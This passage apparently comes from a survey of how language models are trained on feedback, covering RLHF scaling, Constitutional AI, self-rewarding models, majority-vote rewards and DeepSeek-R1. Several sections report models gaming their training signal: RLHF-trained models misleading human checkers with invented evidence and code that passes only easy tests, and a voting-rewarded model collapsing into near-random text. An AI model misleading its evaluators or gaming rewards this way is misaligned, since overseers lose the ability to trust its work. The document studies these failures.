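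The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, but every round has to wait for people to supply new labels. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. By their account, fresh labels also do not reduce the simple noise that α captures.

Collecting a larger pile of comparisons in advance has weak returns too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as

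√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41 percent. It also makes sense to let the policy drift further only as fast as log M grows. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a reward model with 70 billion weights as the judge, √log M fitted the results much better than a straight line did. For the smallest imitation, it explained 99 percent of the variation, against 57 percent for the line. A plain log M did almost as well, so the exact curve remains uncertain, but the returns diminish steeply on either one.

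In both the theory and the experiments, all the comparisons came before the optimisation. The result makes it unlikely that a laboratory could buy one enormous set of labels and then run the loop for a long time without people. It doesn't show that labels on the newest policy's answers would have equally poor returns, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the judge cannot tell

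In these experiments the gold judge was right by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and training can steer a model towards answers they misjudge. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people check the answers of two small language models before and after RLHF. One task was to answer questions about a long passage. The 35 evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was correct. The other task was to write programs. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

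RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. On the reading task, with a reward model specific to that task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. They accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers, up from 41 percent. On the programming task, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. Wrong answers now came with selective or invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

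In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had found that evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. People did judge the final programs.

Time pressure explains some of the mistakes, since the correct answers on the reading task had come from people without a time limit. Longer reviews don't guarantee that people will catch errors, though. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience with Python and still caught far fewer deliberately planted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The programmers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The bugs were unusually hard, because the people who planted them had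 looked for ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. But CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. This kind of help lets human judges assess more than they could unaided, but it also means that part of the feedback comes from a model, rather than all of it as when a model does the judging.

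Professionals outside AI companies miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a trial court order that relied on non-existent cases from a lawyer's filing and was later thrown out by an appeal court. Peer reviewers at leading conferences also missed invented references in papers. Anyone could have caught these errors by looking up the citations, so the reviewers and the court lacked attention more than ability. Checking a written proof takes both attention and ability. According to *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), a subtle error in an AI-written proof can spread through the whole argument, and finding it takes costly expert review.

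Researchers could count the mistakes in each of these cases because someone eventually knew the right answer. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) worry about a harder case, in which a model matches or exceeds its supervisors and their feedback no longer contains enough information to improve it. That seems likely for some tasks, but it is hard to test with human judges alone, because the researchers would need to know more than the judges about the right answer.

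### What the laboratories still buy

AI companies still buy human judgement, and in growing amounts. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to assess models and supply training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build AI models.

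Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $410 million for those six months. At the assumed $100 an hour, that would pay for eight runs in which an expert spends an hour on each of 512,000 answers. Volume and cost are therefore less of an obstacle for the richest laboratories than they first appear, but each run would still have to wait at every update for the experts to judge the answers.

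Much of that delay disappears if people write tasks instead of judging answers. The run above uses 64,000 prompts. If an expert needs an hour to write each one with a reliable automatic check, the work takes 32 person-years instead of 256, no one has to score the answers, and the next run can reuse the tasks. Mercor moved in this direction in July, when it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments in which agents can practise (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). But many kinds of legal or medical work don't allow a reliable automatic check.

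Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more capable models increase the need for specialised knowledge, because every job will need agents that somebody has to train and evaluate. Foody sells that knowledge, but investors have backed the argument with $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. The company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

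The spending is good evidence that human data is still worth buying, since several well-funded laboratories pay for it despite a strong incentive to automate it. It is weaker evidence against Yang and colleagues' worry, because spending would also rise if ordinary contractors could no longer correct the best models and each useful label needed a rarer, more expensive expert. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how much a model improves per dollar of expert data, and we can't work that out from Mercor's revenue.

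## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model judges its own answers

InstructGPT's reward model could score any number of answers, but it had learned from people's rankings. Anthropic replaced some such rankings with a language model's judgments, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without asking people which answers were harmful. Instead, its researchers wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. Under one of them, the better of two answers is the one more typical of a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

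First, a model that already followed instructions answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, doing this four times per prompt. Anthropic trained a base model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

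The newly trained model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model used a principle to choose between them. The feedback model's probability for each answer became the label, so 0.8 for answer A counted as an 80 percent preference. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Anthropic combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran RL much as OpenAI had. Human testers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm.

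People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and supplied all the helpfulness labels. Over-optimisation also persisted. Models that Anthropic trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies.

### One model as writer and judge

The feedback model in Constitutional AI stayed the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them, so that training might improve its judging as well as its answers. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a base model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 instructions and answers that people had written. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging in which the scores agreed with people's rankings of the same answers. This produced the first version, M1.

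M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt. It scored each answer three times on a scale up to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and averaged the three scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. Training on these pairs turned M1 into M2, which repeated the process to produce M3. In the main experiment, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The model in training wrote its own prompts only in an additional test.

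The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, but in place of a learned reward it puts the change in an answer's probability:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the better answer, y₂ is the worse one, and π₀ is the model at the start of the round. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With the β of 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.63 once the better answer is twice as likely as it was at the start and the worse one is half as likely.

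| Version | Self-judged pairs used to train it | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | none | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has GPT-4 pick the better answer to each of 805 prompts. The rates doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later versions again did better. This supports the GPT-4 result but doesn't rule out an effect of length.

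The agreement figures matter more for recursive self-improvement, because the judge is part of the improver. Agreement rose by 3 points over two rounds, although the model saw no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model had become better at following instructions, including the instruction to judge. The original examples, which relied on human rankings, had contributed far more, raising agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The wording of the scoring instructions also had a larger effect than the two rounds. When the researchers described the five-point scale as a choice between quality levels instead of points to add up, agreement before the judging examples was only 26.6 percent, compared with 65.1 percent.

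The gains were weakest in maths and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, M3 scored 57.7 percent, slightly below M1's 60.3 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, and they expect the improvement to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve performance in maths by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

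### Why judging can be easier than writing

It isn't obvious that this should work at all, since the judge has learned nothing that the writer hasn't. But recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity, the generation–verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The model f writes the answers and the model g judges them. J is the average true quality of a set of answers, and û_g is the score g gives an answer. The function w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", so f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after g has filtered them. When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model.

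Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. As judge, it keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 kept answers, 60 percent are right, compared with 40 percent of all the answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If training on the kept answers works perfectly, the next version will be right 60 percent of the time. The judge made many mistakes, but it kept a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If it had kept half of each, the gap would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from its own judgments.

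Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of base models, using 128 answers per question. On maths problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before judging. The smallest models mostly had none, although they solved some of the problems. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, whose errors were harder to spot.

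On trivia questions the gap was close to zero for every model, since a model that has never learned a fact can't check it either. Qwen-2 72B, for example, answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than a percentage point. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is easy in principle, yet only the largest models had a gap on small 4-by-4 puzzles. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering raised the share of correct solutions from 9 to 26 percent. Models probably need some practice at checking a particular kind of task, and they are more likely to have had it in pretraining for maths than for Sudoku.

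When the researchers repeated the cycle on maths problems, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less diverse. They became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but less likely to find any correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge rejected rare answers even when they were right. Self-judging thus gives the loop the automatic feedback that Borovykh calls for, but reduces exploration.

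### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

A model that has learned a wrong date will write it and then mark it as correct. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that a separately trained critic gives better results. Adding more copies of the model doesn't necessarily help, because models with the same biases tend to agree by the end of a debate. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. According to work by Tan and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, when reward depends on confidence, training most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about.

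Repeated training on generated text carries a different risk, model collapse, in which each generation of models loses more of the variety in the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* why rare cases disappear first. If an expression appears in one of every thousand documents, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the expression may never produce it, and a successor trained only on that model's output then cannot learn it. In a simple mathematical model with a fixed sample size, the variety eventually shrinks to nothing.

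Their experiment with language models was less dramatic. They trained OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia text and had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset. They then trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well than the first but still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

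Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw old data away. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but did as well as the first model or slightly better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Larger amounts of purely generated data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so the original stories themselves made a difference. A model that generated images of faces still got worse when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when data was replaced.

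They also proved a version of this result for linear models. When new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, generation *i* adds only about 1/i² as much, because each new generation's data is a smaller share of the total. The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

This reply is convincing about model collapse, and it removes one reason to think that self-training must fail. But accumulation only keeps the models from getting worse. Improvement requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and in both studies every generated text went into the training data. A judge could remove many of the errors, though Song and colleagues' results suggest that it may also remove rare good answers.

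### Letting the answers vote

Where answers are short enough to compare, a model can do without any explicit judgment. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a maths model with 7 billion weights solve each problem 32 times and used this reward:

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

On two sets of training problems, the model did about as well on new tests as one trained with the true answers. At its best, it roughly doubled the base model's accuracy. On a third, harder set, it improved equally fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all 32 attempts agreed.

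*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked a science question about how much sucrose a solution needs. The model worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated question about a wheel. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a rephrased copy of each question as a cross-check. Accuracy held steady with this method, while it declined sharply with ordinary majority voting.

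The early success is harder to explain than the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, the reward drives a model towards its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. Yet models trained this way learn to solve problems they used to get wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to the other problems in the batch used for each weight update. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other problems account for the rest.

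Correct labels push the weights partly in a common direction, so in a large batch of B problems their combined effect grows in proportion to B. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only in proportion to √B. The error then shrinks as 1/√B relative to the useful part of the update, so a batch four times as large halves it. In one batch the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those problems.

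Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the true labels. Flipping up to 30 percent of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share according to a rule about answer length ruined it. So whether the mistakes share a pattern matters more than how often the feedback is wrong. The finding held for five models with up to 8 billion weights, but only for one update at a time. A full training run with true labels still gave better results. The finding also fits the collapse, since voting should fail on common misconceptions, or when a model sees the same problems so often that its errors build up.

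### Rubrics and trained judges

Voting is no use for essays or medical advice, where no two answers are identical. A widespread approach to such tasks is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) attaches a separate list to each prompt, with a weight for each item. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

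For a question about chest pain, "tells the patient when to call an ambulance" might have a weight of 5, "asks about current medication" 3, and "avoids jargon" 2. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 0.7. An exact check against an answer key is a special case with only one criterion.

Rubrics can help even where an exact check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites one project that got better results by combining exact checks on closed problems with rubrics on open questions than by using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that reached the right answer. Someone still has to choose the criteria, and a model usually decides whether an answer meets them. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by models are getting closer to those written by experts. A rubric narrows the judge's task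 and makes its decisions easier to inspect, but answers get no credit for qualities the rubric leaves out.

Language models used as judges agree with people about 80 percent of the time on a well-known test of conversation. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons, though on a different test. The judges' remaining disagreements with people are a problem because they include shared mistakes, which don't cancel out. Judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers, and they sometimes invent criteria, as *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, a learned reward model gave a measurably worse direction for the update than majority voting did. A judge with a high average accuracy and a bias towards length could well be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose errors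 are scattered.

Judges also struggle with the work that matters most for automating AI research. SoundnessBench, one of the tests in Chen and colleagues' survey, consists of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, together with the reviewers' ratings of their soundness. All twelve leading models tested tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. Several groups are trying to train the judge along with the writer, which might help. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

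### How far each kind of feedback carries

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers in four levels, with proof checkers at the top. Tests that run the output come second because they are reliable but incomplete. Learned judges, including reward models and language models with rubrics, come third. A model's own confidence or agreement with itself comes last. Lower levels cover more tasks but are easier to fool. Demonstrated gains across the 1,250 papers were larger where the verifier was stronger, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

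Majority voting doesn't quite fit the ranking, because it belongs to the lowest level but kept pace with true answers on maths problems for hundreds of steps and guided updates better than a learned reward model. The ranking may be better at predicting how long a loop can safely run than how fast it improves at first. Even a high rank doesn't guarantee a long safe run, since the survey also includes a code model whose success rate rose and then collapsed although its reward came from an exact check.

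The Mirror Loop experiment, also in the survey, isolates the effect of outside feedback. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. By the end, their changes carried 55 percent less new information, as the models began rewording their work instead of revising it. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

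## DeepSeek-R1: a program checks the answers

When a task has an answer key or a set of tests, a program can check every answer during training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning could improve a language model's reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a detailed account of how it had done the same. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

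### Five million answers in eight days

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. It left out human demonstrations, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, because they might have limited the model to human ways of solving problems. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. This training produced R1-Zero.

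The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the answer key and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program ran tests. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models during long RL runs.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek's software scored the 512 answers and used the scores to update the weights. Over 10,400 steps, the software scored 5.3 million answers. The run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, or one update every 69 seconds on average. Renting the chips would have cost about $202,000, excluding pretraining. At two minutes per answer, people would have needed 89 person-years to do the scoring.

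On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Memorised problems probably don't explain much of this. The finished R1, which DeepSeek built with further stages of training, solved 75 percent of the 2025 contest, held after its training.

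The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. In a longer answer, the model can try an approach, find an error and start again. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. But DeepSeek had some influence on the timing, because it doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped.

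In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Borovykh suspects that R1-Zero reused patterns from human-written reasoning. DeepSeek also found that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether such material was necessary, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version with ordinary instruction training. RL can therefore improve a model without examples of o1-style reasoning, but this experiment doesn't show how much such examples helped R1-Zero.

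DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's tree search, without much success. A text has so many possible continuations that the researchers had to limit how far each branch could grow, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. R1-Zero's exploration came only from sampling different answers to the same question.

### Learning from a group of answers

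Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in 2024 and which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard algorithm for RLVR. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

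Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely. When two of eight attempts at the median function pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, and a single wrong one gets −2.65.

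The training program then changes the weights to increase the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for instance, once a right answer has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective until the next batch. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, as in InstructGPT, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point. That would be risky with a reward model, which becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers, but an answer key is just as accurate on them.

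A model trained with GRPO still learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a question "inert training data". If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.8 percent in a group of eight (1 − 0.999⁸) and 1.6 percent in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used. If the model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, 93 percent of groups of 16 contain a success.

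How much RL can do therefore depends on the base model. DeepSeek's first experiments, with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights improved substantially. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, which suggests that RL can work on a small model with enough mathematical training.

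The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution. DeepSeek's data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. Even with eight options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 88 percent of groups of 16 answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether cutting the written reasoning short changes the model's answer, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers alone didn't reliably produce reasoning that passed these tests.

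### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL-trained models could solve any problems that their base models couldn't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem with success rate *p*, the chance of this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

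Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent. After RL, it solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 6 to 45 percent. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model scores 99.7 percent on average and the trained model only 50 percent.

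Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights to versions that other researchers had trained by RL. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and questions about images gave similar results.

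With many attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

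Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, did extend what the smaller models could solve. In an earlier, related result from DeepSeek, a 32-billion-weight model reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, while the same base model reached 72.6 percent after training on R1's answers. But distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can't explain how the best model improves.

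Other results suggest the opposite. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed clearly ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose. However, the test stopped at 16 attempts, which is often too few for the base models to catch up. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

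*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the most useful explanation for the conflict. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue of the earlier study.) The researchers trained small models, with 100 million weights, and controlled all of their training data. Pretraining used artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used problems from one of several ranges of difficulty. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

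On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved the first attempt but never pass@128. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. RL thus extended the model's abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Mathematics and programming make up much of ordinary pretraining data, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no such gains.

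Cai and colleagues turned this into a training method. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they showed it a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and then ran RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. This is evidence that a few good examples can get RL started, but the new solutions came from the teacher, so it isn't evidence that RL can find such solutions by itself.

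As of 2026, the best-supported view is that standard RL on familiar tasks mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that RL can add new abilities when the tasks are just beyond what the model can usually do. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the largest in these comparisons had 32 billion weights. Even RL that only makes short skills more reliable could make longer tasks learnable. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 70 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, which is often enough for RL to learn from.

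### Proof checkers and the mathematics of 2026

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because it is hard to tell whether a written proof is correct. A proof checker removes this difficulty. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. A Lean proof that the median function is correct would cover every possible list.

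The remaining risk is that someone has stated the wrong theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may therefore mean something different from what its author intended. In the forum thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, posted by cod1r, an employee of Harmonic, which developed the proving system Aristotle, explained that once Lean accepts a proof, there is no doubt that it is correct, provided that the formal statement says what people meant.

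AI systems had proved major theorems by late 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company formalised its results fully in Lean. OpenAI also proved a result in quantum information theory that Yuen describes as a favourite problem in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and had made little progress on the problem with GPT-5.5 about a month before receiving OpenAI's proof.

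These theorems go well beyond competition answers, but they don't settle the dispute about RL. That would require giving the base models the same number of attempts and the same tools. Lean's role in training is less clear than its role in checking. The Harmonic employee believed that Aristotle had translated an existing informal proof of the Erdős problem into Lean. If so, the checker confirmed a solution rather than helping a model find it. AlphaProof, which learned from millions of proofs that a checker had verified, is much clearer evidence that this feedback can train a model. Borovykh also mentions two start-ups, Harmonic and Logos Research, that are using such environments to build AI for mathematics.

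### Problems, answers and tests

DeepSeek's program could score millions of answers because other people had already written many of the problems and solutions it relied on. The RL data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics problems with answers, mostly from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects with tests for the repairs, and 15,000 logic problems.

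The contest websites didn't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, V2.5, write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and kept those that exposed errors in known wrong solutions. So an older model helped build the feedback for a newer one, but DeepSeek used contestants' solutions to select the tests.

Borovykh describes later projects that have automated more of this work. Qwen3's developers used larger models to prepare reference answers and had people check them. For Olmo 3, a model wrote variations of programming problems, each with a solution and tests, and the developers kept those whose solution passed. The tests can still be wrong, because one misunderstanding can affect both the solution and the tests. For longer tasks, another project started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, kept those that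 people had accepted and that included tests, and had an AI agent build a working copy of each software environment. Some newer systems also write their own tasks, as Absolute Zero does.

Even a reliable test can be too slow for training. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, R1 solved 49.2 percent of the repair tasks, compared with 42.0 percent for the ordinary chat model V3. The gap was larger on the AIME 2024 math competition, where R1 scored 79.8 percent and V3 scored 39.2 percent.

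### Tasks without a check

Many valuable tasks have no answer key, so it matters whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to them. Comparing three DeepSeek models helps show whether they do. V3-Base is the starting point for the other two. R1-Zero added only RL with automatic checks, while V3 added conventional training in following instructions and answering users.

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 |
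|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4) | not reported | 24.7 | 70.0 |

R1-Zero improved on factual questions that were not the focus of its training, perhaps because writing out its reasoning helped it use what it had learned in pretraining. But the gains did not extend to every task that a program can check, since R1-Zero became worse at following instructions. Its answers to open-ended requests were much weaker than V3's. They were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

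R1's later development separates the effects better. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples in a readable style, then ran RL mainly on reasoning. During this stage, the score on MMLU-Pro rose from 74.1 to 83.8 percent. The score on AlpacaEval rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and the score on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that RL on reasoning had limited influence on how well the model met people's preferences.

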